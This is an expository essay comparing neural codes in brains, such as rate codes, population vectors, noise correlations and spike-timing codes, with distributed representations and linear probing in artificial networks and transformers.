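# Rate and spike-timing codes as a model for distributed information in AI systems

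## What a neural code is, in brains and in artificial networks

A neural code is a systematic relation between a variable, such as the brightness of a light or the direction of an arm movement, and the activity of the nerve cells that represent it. Since the 1920s neuroscientists have argued about whether the information is carried by how often the cells fire, exactly when they fire, or which of them fire together. People who study artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, face a similar problem. They can record every number inside a model, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, and the information about any one thing is usually spread across many of them.

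### Neurons and spikes

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires a spike if the combined input is strong enough. A spike is an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the neuron's output fibre to other neurons. A neuron's spikes are all nearly alike, and a stronger stimulus does not make them larger, so neuroscientists generally discard their shape and keep only the list of times the neuron fired, called a spike train.

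Suppose an experimenter records one neuron for 100 milliseconds after showing an animal a picture. After picture A, the neuron fires at 12, 25 and 31 milliseconds; after picture B, it fires at 44, 71 and 93. A rate code keeps only the number of spikes in the window, which is three for both pictures (30 spikes per second), so it cannot distinguish A from B. A spike-timing code also keeps the times of the spikes, to some finite precision. If the window is divided into ten 10-millisecond bins, with 1 for a bin that contains a spike and 0 for a bin that doesn't, picture A gives 0111000000 and picture B gives 0000100101.

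If no bin ever holds more than one spike, the count can take 11 values (about 3.5 bits) and the binary pattern can take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ (10 bits). These are upper limits, and real neurons stay well below them because their responses do not repeat exactly. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (Panzeri, Engel and Celotto, 2026) explains that high information requires responses that vary little between trials of the same stimulus but a lot between different stimuli. If the spikes in the example jittered by 50 milliseconds between trials, the fine bins would mostly record noise.

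### Units, layers and the parts of a transformer

The basic element of an ordinary artificial network is a unit, which outputs a single number, called its activation, instead of firing. To compute it, the unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) writes the activation of one unit as a number $h_i$ and those of a whole layer as a vector $\mathbf{h}$, with one dimension per unit. Most of the mathematics of distributed information concerns this vector.

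A review of brain-inspired computing, *Integration of neuromorphic AI in event-driven distributed digitized systems*, classifies artificial networks as using rate codes. The comparison is natural because activations and firing rates are both graded quantities with no time stamp, but it is inexact. Many activations can be negative, unlike firing rates. A neuron's spike count also varies across repetitions of the same stimulus, whereas a trained network normally computes the same activation for the same input.

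Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers communicate only through it. The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers contain attention heads, which read information from the stream at one token and write it into the stream at another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within each token position, and researchers call their units MLP neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

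Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get the same model behaviour. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a particular coordinate means, and one has to ask about directions instead. It is at least sensible to ask what a single MLP neuron responds to, since each neuron applies its function to its own sum and a rotation would change the result. However, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical neuron responds to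 several unrelated things.

### A code needs a decoder

*Time Is of the Essence*, a review of neural codes and oscillations, defines the neural coding problem as finding which aspects of activity convey distinctions that serve some informational function. On this view, a code has three parts: a variable, a pattern of activity, and a decoder, meaning any procedure that recovers the variable from the pattern. Without a decoder, the question of what a neuron encodes has no definite answer. A decoder that uses the times of the three spikes above can distinguish the pictures, but one that only counts the spikes cannot. Panzeri and colleagues accordingly measure information by how well one can decode the stimulus from a single trial, since an animal has to act on one trial and cannot average over a hundred repetitions as an experimenter can.

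The standard decoder for artificial networks is the linear probe. A researcher runs many texts through a model, labels each one (French or not French, say), and fits a weight for every dimension of the activation vector so that the weighted sum

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$$

comes out positive for French texts and negative for the rest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which credits the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, includes a version that averages the weighted sum over all the tokens of a text, as a baseline for detectors on Google's Gemini models. Neuroscientists had the idea earlier. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe is essentially the same thing as multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way to read brain scans.

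A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract certain information from a model's activations, but it does not show that the model uses that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information in activations, and they warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

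### Three things that "distributed" can mean

Barez and colleagues trace the idea of distributed representation in artificial networks to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators. The term now covers at least three arrangements, which differ in what a researcher would find by looking at one unit.

In a redundant code, many units carry the same information. Suppose three units each output 1 when a text is French and 0 when it is not. Any one of them is enough to give the answer, but using all three reduces errors. If each unit is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time.

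In a shared code, each unit takes part in representing many things. Let the pattern (1, 1, 0) across three units stand for "French", (0, 1, 1) for "poetry" and (1, 0, 1) for "law", and let patterns add when several properties are present. The middle unit is active for French and for poetry, so its activation alone does not settle which of them is there. The three activations together do, because

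$$\text{French} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3),$$

and similar sums recover the other two. With a fourth property the three units could no longer keep all the readouts exact, and a network that stores more properties than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, has to tolerate some error. Sharing has another cost, which Bau takes from the early literature. Suppose one group of units encodes a point's horizontal position and another group its vertical position. One point gives no trouble. Present two points at once, and the activity no longer shows which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one.

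A synergistic code carries its information only in the joint state of its units. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) illustrates this with the exclusive-or function. For example, two units might each output 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely and the text French exactly when the outputs differ. Either output alone leaves the text as likely to be French as not, but the two together determine the answer. A linear probe that gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) positive scores and (0, 0) a negative score must also give (1, 1) a positive score, which is wrong, so it can get at most three of the four cases right. A decoder with one hidden layer of simple units can get all four.

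*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones in the model's activations reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99 per cent. The activations had encoded the board all along, but the first probes targeted the wrong variable. "Black" is an exclusive-or of "mine" and "it is White's turn", because a black piece is mine on Black's turn and the opponent's on White's.

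The difference between sharing and the other two arrangements is easy to lose. Redundancy and synergy describe how the information about one variable is spread over several units, and sharing describes how many variables one unit serves, so a network can be shared and redundant at once. Williams and Beer turned redundancy and synergy into quantities. Write $I(S; R_1, R_2)$ for the information, in bits, that two units jointly give about a variable $S$. They split it into four non-negative parts:

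$$I(S; R_1, R_2) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}.$$

Most codes mix redundant, unique and synergistic information. In one of Williams and Beer's examples with three equally likely outcomes, the first unit fires only for one outcome, the second fires only for another, and neither fires for the third. The total is 1.58 bits, of which 0.58 is redundant, a third of a bit is unique to each unit, and a third of a bit is synergistic. The exact split depends on how one defines redundancy, because the measurable quantities supply only three equations for four unknowns. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that the field has several definitions, some of which rest on incompatible requirements. The distinction matters because, as they describe, redundancy is robust to damage, while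 synergy packs more information into the same number of parts but can break down when one part fails.

*Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* applied this decomposition to recordings from mice in a maze and found pairs of neurons with high redundancy and pairs with high synergy. Pairs should tend towards redundancy when the two neurons have similar tuning (similar average responses to some further variable) and towards synergy when their tuning differs.

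In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the strength of each attention head's output while language models from several families wrote 100-token responses. They then decomposed the information that pairs of heads carried about their own later activity. Heads interacted mostly synergistically in the middle layers and mostly redundantly in the early and late layers. In a model with saved copies from different stages of training, this pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually. I would not read this as evidence that language models store concepts in exclusive-or form, because the information measured was about the heads' own later activity, and the strength of an output leaves out its direction, where one would expect to find a concept.

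### Why the form of the code matters to interpretability

Interpretability researchers want to find out what a model represents, often to check for something unwelcome, such as an intention to deceive. The simplest approach is to look for one unit per concept, which sometimes works. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) notes that researchers have found units selective for particular concepts, which revives an old dispute in neuroscience over "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that respond to one familiar person. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as features extracted with purpose-built tools. But in a shared code, a unit's label is at best one of several that apply, so switching off "the French unit" will damage other things too.

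The usual next step is to use a linear probe to look for one direction per concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the assumption behind this, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. The weak form has plenty of support, but the strong form has counterexamples. The most instructive comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector as they go, to memorise and repeat up to nine tokens. They then tried to change one remembered token by editing the vector.

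In networks with 1,024 units, each position in the sequence had its own set of directions, and edits along those directions worked every time. In networks with 48 or 64 units, the same kind of edit worked about 0 per cent of the time, although these networks repeated 95 to 97 per cent of sequences correctly. The smaller networks used the same directions for every position but gave each position a different scale, much as the digit 3 means different things in 300 and in 30. Edits that respected the scales worked 83 to 87 per cent of the time. Someone using only linear tools would have concluded that the small networks did not store the tokens separately.

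These are tiny networks on a toy task, and they are not transformers, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is. The possibility still matters a great deal. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, most current methods could adapt to features that occupy several dimensions, but if representations turn out not to be linear at all, "it's back to the drawing board".

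Neuroscientists have spent decades working out various forms of neural code and ways to tell them apart. Where that knowledge helps a researcher follow information through an AI system, and where it misleads, depends largely on how the researcher interprets the analogy between brains and artificial networks. As a mathematical likeness, the analogy holds wherever the same equations describe both systems, whatever they are made of. For example, a weighted sum over a population is the same operation on firing rates as on activations, with the same errors. The analogy can also be read as a stronger claim, a prediction that training will produce in artificial networks the kinds of code that evolution and learning have produced in brains. Shared equations cannot establish that claim without measurements on trained networks.

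## How a population of neurons carries a value in its firing rates

Neuroscientists were taking weighted sums of firing rates before interpretability researchers took weighted sums of activations. A single neuron's rate is a poor guide to what it represents, because different stimuli can produce the same rate and the spike count varies from trial to trial. A population of neurons can remove the ambiguity and reduce the noise, though how much it reduces the noise depends on whether the neurons' errors are correlated.

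### Tuning curves and place fields

A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against a stimulus or some other variable. To measure one, an experimenter presents each value of the variable many times, counts the spikes and takes the average. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, did this with rhesus monkeys that reached from a central button to one of eight buttons around it in three-dimensional space. They recorded from motor cortex, a region that helps to control voluntary movement. Of 282 neurons, 224 fitted a simple curve:

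$$r = b + k\cos\phi$$

Here $r$ is the firing rate and $\phi$ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction, the direction for which it fires most. The constant $b$ is the baseline rate, and $k$ sets how strongly direction changes the rate. One neuron had a baseline of 17.4 spikes per second and a $k$ of 17.3, so its rate ranged from almost zero for movements opposite to its preferred direction to about 35 for movements in that direction.

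This curve is broad, so the same neuron would still fire at about 30 spikes per second for a movement 45 degrees away from its preferred direction. The experimenters looked for neurons that fired only for one or two neighbouring directions and found none. A single neuron with this curve cannot indicate a direction, even without noise, because every movement at the same angle to its preferred direction gives the same rate.

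Other tuning curves are narrow bumps. The best-known examples belong to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings (the cell's place field) and mostly stay quiet elsewhere. Different cells have fields in different places, which together cover the space, so at least a few cells are active wherever the animal goes.

Suppose six place cells have fields centred every 20 centimetres along a one-metre track, from 0 to 100. Each cell fires at a peak of 20 spikes per second at the centre of its field, and its rate falls with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. When the animal is at 45 centimetres, the cell centred at 40 fires at 18.9 spikes per second, the cell at 60 fires at 12.1, the cell at 20 fires at 5.0, and the others barely fire. The average of the six centres, weighted by the cells' rates, is 45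 centimetres. The rates together therefore give the animal's position more finely than the spacing of the fields.

A tuning curve also depends on which spikes the experimenter leaves out. Li and Tsien (2017), in *Neural Code*, point out that researchers who study place cells usually keep only the spikes from periods when the animal is running, and discard those from pauses, grooming and eating. A neuron that receives input from place cells gets the discarded spikes too.

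### Variability from trial to trial

The usual first model of a neuron's variability is the Poisson process. At every instant the neuron has a small chance of firing, which depends on its current rate and not on when it last fired. If the expected number of spikes in a window is $\mu$, the probability of counting exactly $n$ is

$$P(n) = \frac{\mu^n e^{-\mu}}{n!},$$

and the variance of the count equals its mean. Shadlen and Newsome (1998), in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, give the example of a neuron with a rate of 40 spikes per second. In 100 milliseconds one expects four spikes from it, but anything from zero to eight would be unremarkable.

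In the visual cortex, the variance of a neuron's spike count is about 1 to 1.5 times the mean. Shadlen and Newsome show the responses of a neuron in the middle temporal area (MT), where most neurons respond to visual motion, to 210 repetitions of the same two-second film of moving dots. Its firing rate rose and fell at the same moments in every repetition, between about 15 and 220 spikes per second. The timing of individual spikes and the gaps between them varied across repetitions, and Shadlen and Newsome regard this variation as noise. Li and Tsien disagree and propose that unusually short or long gaps are the signal.

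### The population vector

The simplest way to combine many broadly tuned neurons is to treat each one as an arrow. Take four neurons whose preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with the tuning curve

$$r_i = 20 + 15\cos(\theta - \theta_i).$$

When a stimulus is at 30 degrees, four neurons with preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees fire at 33, 27.5, 7 and 12.5 spikes per second. Each neuron can be represented by an arrow that points in its preferred direction and has a length equal to its rate. Neuroscientists call the sum of these arrows the population vector. Its horizontal component is $33 - 7 = 26$ and its vertical component is $27.5 - 12.5 = 15$, so it points at $\arctan(15/26) = 30$ degrees. The population vector recovers the stimulus direction even though no neuron in the group has a preferred direction of 30 degrees.

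The baselines cancel here only because the preferred directions come in opposite pairs. If the neuron at 270 degrees dies, the sum of the remaining arrows points at 47 degrees. Subtracting the baseline of 20 from each rate before adding gives 16 degrees, which is only slightly closer to the correct value of 30. A decoder that subtracts the baseline and also counts the 90-degree neuron twice, to make up for the missing neuron, gets back to 30.

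Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner used changes from baseline as their arrow lengths, and the sum over 224 neurons pointed close to the direction in which the monkey moved. Two years later, in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988) repeated the analysis with 475 neurons and reported an average error of 14.6 degrees with their main set of weights. Using raw firing rates instead gave errors of 34 to 35 degrees. When they recalculated the summed vector every 20 milliseconds, it pointed towards the target 160 milliseconds before the arm began to move.

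They also worked out that the population vector is exactly right if each tuning curve is symmetric around its preferred direction, the preferred directions are spread evenly, and baselines and modulation strengths are unrelated to preferred direction. The four-neuron group meets these conditions, but losing one neuron leaves its preferred directions unevenly spread.

In the 1988 study, the researchers estimated how much the population vector would vary across different samples of neurons and different trials, and found that 95 per cent of vectors fell within about 11 degrees of their average. The average error was larger than that, so much of it was probably a systematic bias in the method, which more neurons of the same kind would not remove. The researchers also simulated each neuron's trial-to-trial noise separately, so their finding that precision levels off at around 150 neurons does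 not account for noise that neurons share.

### Better decoders and the limit on all of them

The population vector ignores how noisy each neuron is. A maximum-likelihood decoder takes this into account: it works out, for every candidate direction, how probable the observed spike counts would be, and picks the direction that makes them most probable. For independent Poisson neurons with tuning curves $f_i(\theta)$ and counts $n_i$ in a window of length $T$, this means choosing the $\theta$ that maximises

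$$\sum_i n_i \log f_i(\theta) - T\sum_i f_i(\theta).$$

In the four-neuron example, the rates add up to 80 for every direction, so the second term doesn't affect which candidate scores highest. Each spike then adds to each candidate's score the logarithm of its neuron's tuning curve at that candidate direction.

Fisher information measures how well any decoder could possibly do. If it equals $I$, an estimate that is right on average cannot have a variance below $1/I$. For independent Poisson neurons,

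$$I(\theta) = T\sum_i \frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{f_i(\theta)},$$

where $f_i'$ is the slope of the tuning curve. The slope appears because a small change in the stimulus is visible only if it changes the rate. A neuron at the very peak of its curve contributes nothing to fine discrimination, however fast it fires. For the stimulus at 30 degrees and a window of one second, the four neurons contribute as follows.

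| Preferred direction | Rate (spikes/s) | Slope (spikes/s per radian) | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 33.0 | −7.5 | 1.7 |
| 90° | 27.5 | +13.0 | 6.1 |
| 180° | 7.0 | +7.5 | 8.0 |
| 270° | 12.5 | −13.0 | 13.5 |

The two neurons that fire least supply almost three quarters of the information, because a Poisson neuron's spike count varies less when its rate is low. The total information of 29.4 allows a standard deviation of 10.6 degrees at best. The population vector, which weights the 0-degree and 180-degree neurons equally, has a standard deviation of about 12.1 degrees. It would need roughly 30 per cent more neurons or time to match the best possible decoder.

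When the noise is not independent, researchers usually work with linear Fisher information, which sets the limit for decoders that use a weighted sum:

$$I = \mathbf{f}'^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbf{f}'.$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}'$ lists the slopes of all the tuning curves, and the matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) explain in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* that the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{f}'$. These weights favour neurons whose firing rates change a lot with the stimulus, and they cancel noise that several neurons share.

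The same formula gives sensible weights for a linear probe that detects French text from a language model's activations. Here $\mathbf{f}'$ is the difference between the average activations for French texts and for other texts, and $\Sigma$ describes how much activations vary among texts with the same label. The "noise" is everything else that differs between one French text and another.

### Why a noisy cortex would need to average

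Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, argued that the cortex transmits a noisy rate code and compensates for the noise with redundancy. Their 1998 paper sets out the argument in detail. A cortical neuron receives 3,000 to 10,000 connections. About 85 per cent of these are excitatory, meaning that a spike arriving there pushes the neuron towards firing. Each such spike takes it 3 to 10 per cent of the way, so 10 to 40 spikes arriving close together should be enough to make it fire. A hundred active inputs would drive it at 200 spikes per second or more, which is about its maximum rate, so a neuron that simply added up its excitation would fire at that rate all the time.

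Shadlen and Newsome's solution is that inhibitory inputs nearly balance the excitatory ones, so the neuron's voltage wanders randomly and occasionally crosses the firing threshold. In their simulations, with several hundred inputs of each type, the output rate stayed close to the average input rate, as it should if neurons are to pass on graded signals. But the output spikes came at almost random times, and one could not recover the detailed timing of the inputs from them. They concluded that neurons transmit the firing rate rather than the detailed timing of spikes.

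A single neuron takes a long time to convey a value precisely. For the neuron above that fires four spikes in 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation is two spikes, or 50 per cent of the mean. Counting spikes for longer would reduce the uncertainty, but an animal often can't wait. Averaging 100 such neurons over the same 100 milliseconds reduces it to 5 per cent if their noise is independent. On this view, the brain uses many neurons to save time. Shadlen and Newsome put the useful size of a pool at 50 to 100 neurons, which is enough to give a usable estimate in the 10 to 50 milliseconds between two spikes of one neuron.

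The argument depends on neurons having many active inputs at once. Shadlen and Newsome themselves contrast this with structures below the cortex, where a few inputs can determine the response and precise timing could survive. Li and Tsien add that neurons fire at precisely repeatable times when experimenters inject a fluctuating current into the cell body. This shows that the spike mechanism isn't the source of the noise, which is compatible with the balanced model, where the irregularity comes from the inputs.

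Even where rates carry the information, a decoder has to count spikes over the right period. In *Bracket Coding*, Samiei, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) decoded images from spikes in mouse visual areas while gradually lengthening the window in which they counted. Accuracy rose up to certain moments, which recurred at consistent times after the image appeared, and then fell as spikes from the next period mixed in.

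A trained artificial network normally produces exactly the same activations each time it gets the same input, so it doesn't need to average across units to reduce noise. Researchers who find several units carrying the same information should look for an explanation other than noisy components.

### Shared noise

The figure of 5 per cent assumes that the neurons' errors are independent, but in a brain they can't be. If each neuron averaged 100 inputs that no other neuron used, and each of those inputs did the same, a neuron three steps along the chain would depend on a million others. Shadlen and Newsome conclude that neurons must share inputs. When a shared input happens to fire at a high rate, all the neurons that receive it are likely to fire at higher rates too.

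*Neural population coding* distinguishes signal correlation from noise correlation. Signal correlation is similarity in tuning, measured by how closely two neurons' average responses agree across stimuli. Noise correlation measures whether their responses fluctuate together when the stimulus stays the same. Two neurons can have either one without the other.

Suppose that each of $N$ neurons has a spike count with variance $s^2$, and that every pair has a noise correlation of $c$. The sum of their counts has a variance of $Ns^2$ from the individual neurons plus $N(N-1)cs^2$ from the pairs. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

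$$s^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + c\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\right].$$

As neurons are added, the first term shrinks and the second approaches $cs^2$ from below. With $s^2 = 10$, the standard deviation of the average, in spikes, is as follows.

| Neurons | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A correlation of 0.1 is barely visible in a plot of two neurons' spike counts, but when every pair in a population has it, averaging a hundred neurons reduces noise only about as much as averaging nine independent ones. Adding another 900 neurons barely reduces the noise further. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) found in simulations that correlated noise also limits how faithfully an averaged rate can follow a changing signal.

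This helped explain a puzzling experiment. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, trained monkeys to judge which of two opposite ways a cloud of dots was moving. Most of the dots jumped at random, and the researchers varied the small proportion that moved together. The researchers recorded from 216 neurons in MT, one at a time, matching the size, speed and direction of the motion to each neuron. They could then work out how well an observer using only that neuron's spikes would have done on the same trials as the monkey.

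Earlier comparisons had mostly found that only the best neurons came close to the animal's performance, but Britten and colleagues found that most MT neurons were about as sensitive as the whole monkey. Variation in the dots was not the source of the noise, since the results did not change when the experimenters tested 56 neurons with the same dot pattern on every repetition. If the monkey were averaging a hundred such neurons with independent noise, it should have been about ten times as sensitive as any one of them. Britten and colleagues suggested that the decision drew either on very few neurons or on many whose noise was partly shared.

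Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously and found an average noise correlation of 0.12. By the formula above, simple averaging over neurons with that correlation can improve on a single neuron by at most a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.12}$, or 2.9. This closes most of the gap between one and ten. *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* adds support by reporting that the random fluctuations of MT neurons correlated with the monkey's choices. A neuron that fluctuates with the rest of the pool should predict the decision, whereas one among many independent neurons would hardly affect it. These results don't prove that shared noise limits the monkey's performance, since a monkey that made poor use of good signals could perform the same.

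### Which correlations set a lasting limit

The formula for the average also assumes that a plain average is the right decoder, as it would be if all the neurons had the same tuning. Suppose instead that half of the 100 neurons fire more as the stimulus increases and the other half fire less, with the correlation still at 0.1. The natural decoder now adds the counts from the first half and subtracts those from the second. Noise that raises all the counts together cancels in the subtraction, and the standard deviation falls from 1.04 to 0.30. That is slightly lower than it would be with no correlation, so the same correlation that limits a population with identical tuning helps this one.

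The activity of a population can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A change in the stimulus moves the average position of the point in some direction, and noise scatters the point around that average. Only scatter along that direction makes the two stimuli harder to tell apart. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) reviews recordings from the retina and cortex in which the particular structure of the correlations benefited the code. The average strength of correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much information a population holds.

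Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the kind that does impose a limit. They call them differential correlations: the covariance between two neurons is proportional to the product of the slopes of their tuning curves. In the earlier notation,

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{f}'\mathbf{f}'^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma_0$ covers all the other noise. Noise of this form shifts the population exactly as a small change in the stimulus would, so no decoder can tell the two apart. If $I_0$ is the information that the population would hold without it, the actual information is

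$$I = \frac{I_0}{1 + \varepsilon I_0},$$

which cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$ however many neurons there are. If $\varepsilon$ is one square degree, the estimate will always have a standard deviation of at least one degree.

Differential correlations can also be tiny. Suppose each neuron alone would supply 0.01 units of information per square degree, with noise that is otherwise independent. An $\varepsilon$ of one square degree then adds a correlation of only about 0.01 between any two neurons. That is enough to stop information from growing, though it is a tenth of the correlation that was harmless in the example with opposite tuning. Moreno-Bote and colleagues warn that differential correlations will probably be masked by larger, harmless ones, and recommend looking for the effect of differential correlations on a decoder instead.

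*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives a good reason to expect them, which is that cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population of neurons. Any error in that input is indistinguishable from a signal when it reaches the cortex. If a line is tilted by 30 degrees but the input from the eye corresponds to 31, every cortical neuron will respond as if the tilt were 31.

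### What large recordings have found

The test is to record many neurons at once and see whether information levels off as more of them enter the analysis. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice that watched faint stripes drift in eight directions. Information grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys noise correlations but leaves tuning curves intact, it grew in a straight line. They then fitted the curve

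$$I_N = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{aN} + \dfrac{1}{I_\infty}},$$

where $a$ is the information that each neuron would add by itself and $I_\infty$ is the eventual ceiling. The fit predicted that tens of thousands of neurons would hold 95 per cent of the available information, out of the hundreds of thousands in mouse V1.

Kafashan and colleagues also checked whether a few neurons carried most of the information. For one pair of directions, a chosen subset of about 30 per cent of the recorded neurons held 90 per cent of the information. The same neurons held only about 55 per cent of the information about a neighbouring pair. No subset was much better than a random one across all directions. A researcher who finds a small set of informative units for one distinction, in a brain or in an artificial network, should therefore test that set on other distinctions before concluding that it stores the variable.

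Moosavi and colleagues dispute the ceiling on information. They reanalysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice, which had viewed still gratings tilted at between 43 and 47 degrees. They split the noise into separate directions in the population space and measured how strong each was and how closely it lined up with the signal. The strongest noise overlapped with the signal, as expected if differential correlations were present. But enough of the signal lay in directions with little noise for information to keep growing as neurons were added. In one mouse, they estimated that information grows roughly as $N^{0.52}$ with no upper limit, where $N$ is the number of neurons, so doubling $N$ raises information by about 43 per cent.

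Their criticism of the earlier work is persuasive. A curve with a ceiling can fit a limited range of data very well even when no ceiling exists. When they simulated a population with unlimited information and applied an earlier method that keeps only some of the dimensions, information appeared to level off, because discarding the weak dimensions had removed much of the signal. But their own conclusion is also an extrapolation, since it assumes that the patterns they found in about 20,000 neurons continue indefinitely. They accept that information in a real brain must eventually stop growing, because V1 has a finite number of neurons and cannot carry more information about the image than the retina supplies.

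Both groups agree that noise correlations make V1 redundant and that useful information continues to accumulate over thousands of neurons, far more than the 50 to 100 at which Shadlen and Newsome expected pooling to stop helping. Shadlen and Newsome's decoder averages neurons with similar tuning, while the decoders in the recent analyses can weight each neuron separately and so subtract much of the shared noise.

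## How the timing of spikes carries information

In a spike-timing code, the times of spikes carry information that a spike count leaves out. These codes differ in their reference point for spike times, which can be the start of the stimulus, the neuron's own previous spike, the spikes of other neurons, or a rhythm that many neurons share. The reference point matters because a downstream neuron has no access to the experimenter's clock and can use only the timing information in its own inputs.

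### Five timing codes and what it takes to read them

Latency is the delay between the start of a stimulus and a neuron's first spike. A strongly driven neuron reaches its firing threshold sooner, so latency usually falls as the stimulus gets closer to the neuron's preferred stimulus. A latency code is fast because each neuron needs to fire only once and the decoder doesn't have to wait for a counting window to end. But a downstream neuron can't use the latency unless it also receives a signal marking when the stimulus began.

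An interval code uses the gap between successive spikes of one neuron. Each gap is measured from the neuron's own previous spike, so the code needs no outside reference. It needs a synapse (the junction where one neuron's spikes act on another) whose effect depends on the gap. Many real synapses have this property to some degree. A spike that closely follows another has a stronger effect than usual at some synapses and a weaker effect at others. In *Synaptic facilitation and learning of multiplexed neural signals*, Crook, Rast and colleagues (2025) built model synapses that learn to respond to a particular interval. In a small demonstration network, different synapses specialised in different intervals. The model relaxes biological realism, so it shows that such learning is possible in principle, not that brains do it.

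A synchrony code uses near-simultaneous firing by different neurons. Its reader is a coincidence detector, a neuron in which the effect of each incoming spike fades quickly. Suppose each incoming spike raises the neuron's voltage by 1 unit, the rise decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the neuron fires at 1.5 units. Two spikes separated by $\Delta$ milliseconds make it fire if

$$1 + e^{-\Delta/5} \geq 1.5,$$

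which holds for gaps of up to 3.5 milliseconds. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the neuron would accept gaps of up to 14 milliseconds and would be a much poorer detector of synchrony.

An order code uses only the order in which a group of neurons fire. If each of $N$ neurons fires once, there are $N!$ possible orders. Five neurons have 120 possible orders, which can carry up to 6.9 bits, even though every neuron's spike count is the same. Simon Thorpe and colleagues proposed that a neuron could read this order if each spike it received weakened the effect of later ones. Suppose each spike halves the effect of those that follow, and the reading neuron's connections from neurons A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. The order A, B, C then produces $3 + 1 + 0.25 = 4.25$ units, while C, B, A produces $1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75$. No other order produces more than 4, so a reading neuron with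 a threshold of 4.1 responds only to A, B, C.

A phase code carries information in the timing of spikes relative to an oscillation, a rhythmic rise and fall in the electrical activity of a brain region. The best-known example comes from the place cells of the hippocampus. When a rat runs, its hippocampus has a strong oscillation called theta, which repeats roughly every eighth of a second. In 1993, John O'Keefe and Michael Recce discovered that a place cell's spikes come earlier in each successive theta cycle as the rat crosses the cell's place field, which they called phase precession. The first spikes come near the peak of the theta wave, those at the centre of the field come near the trough, and by the far edge the spikes have shifted earlier by about a whole cycle.

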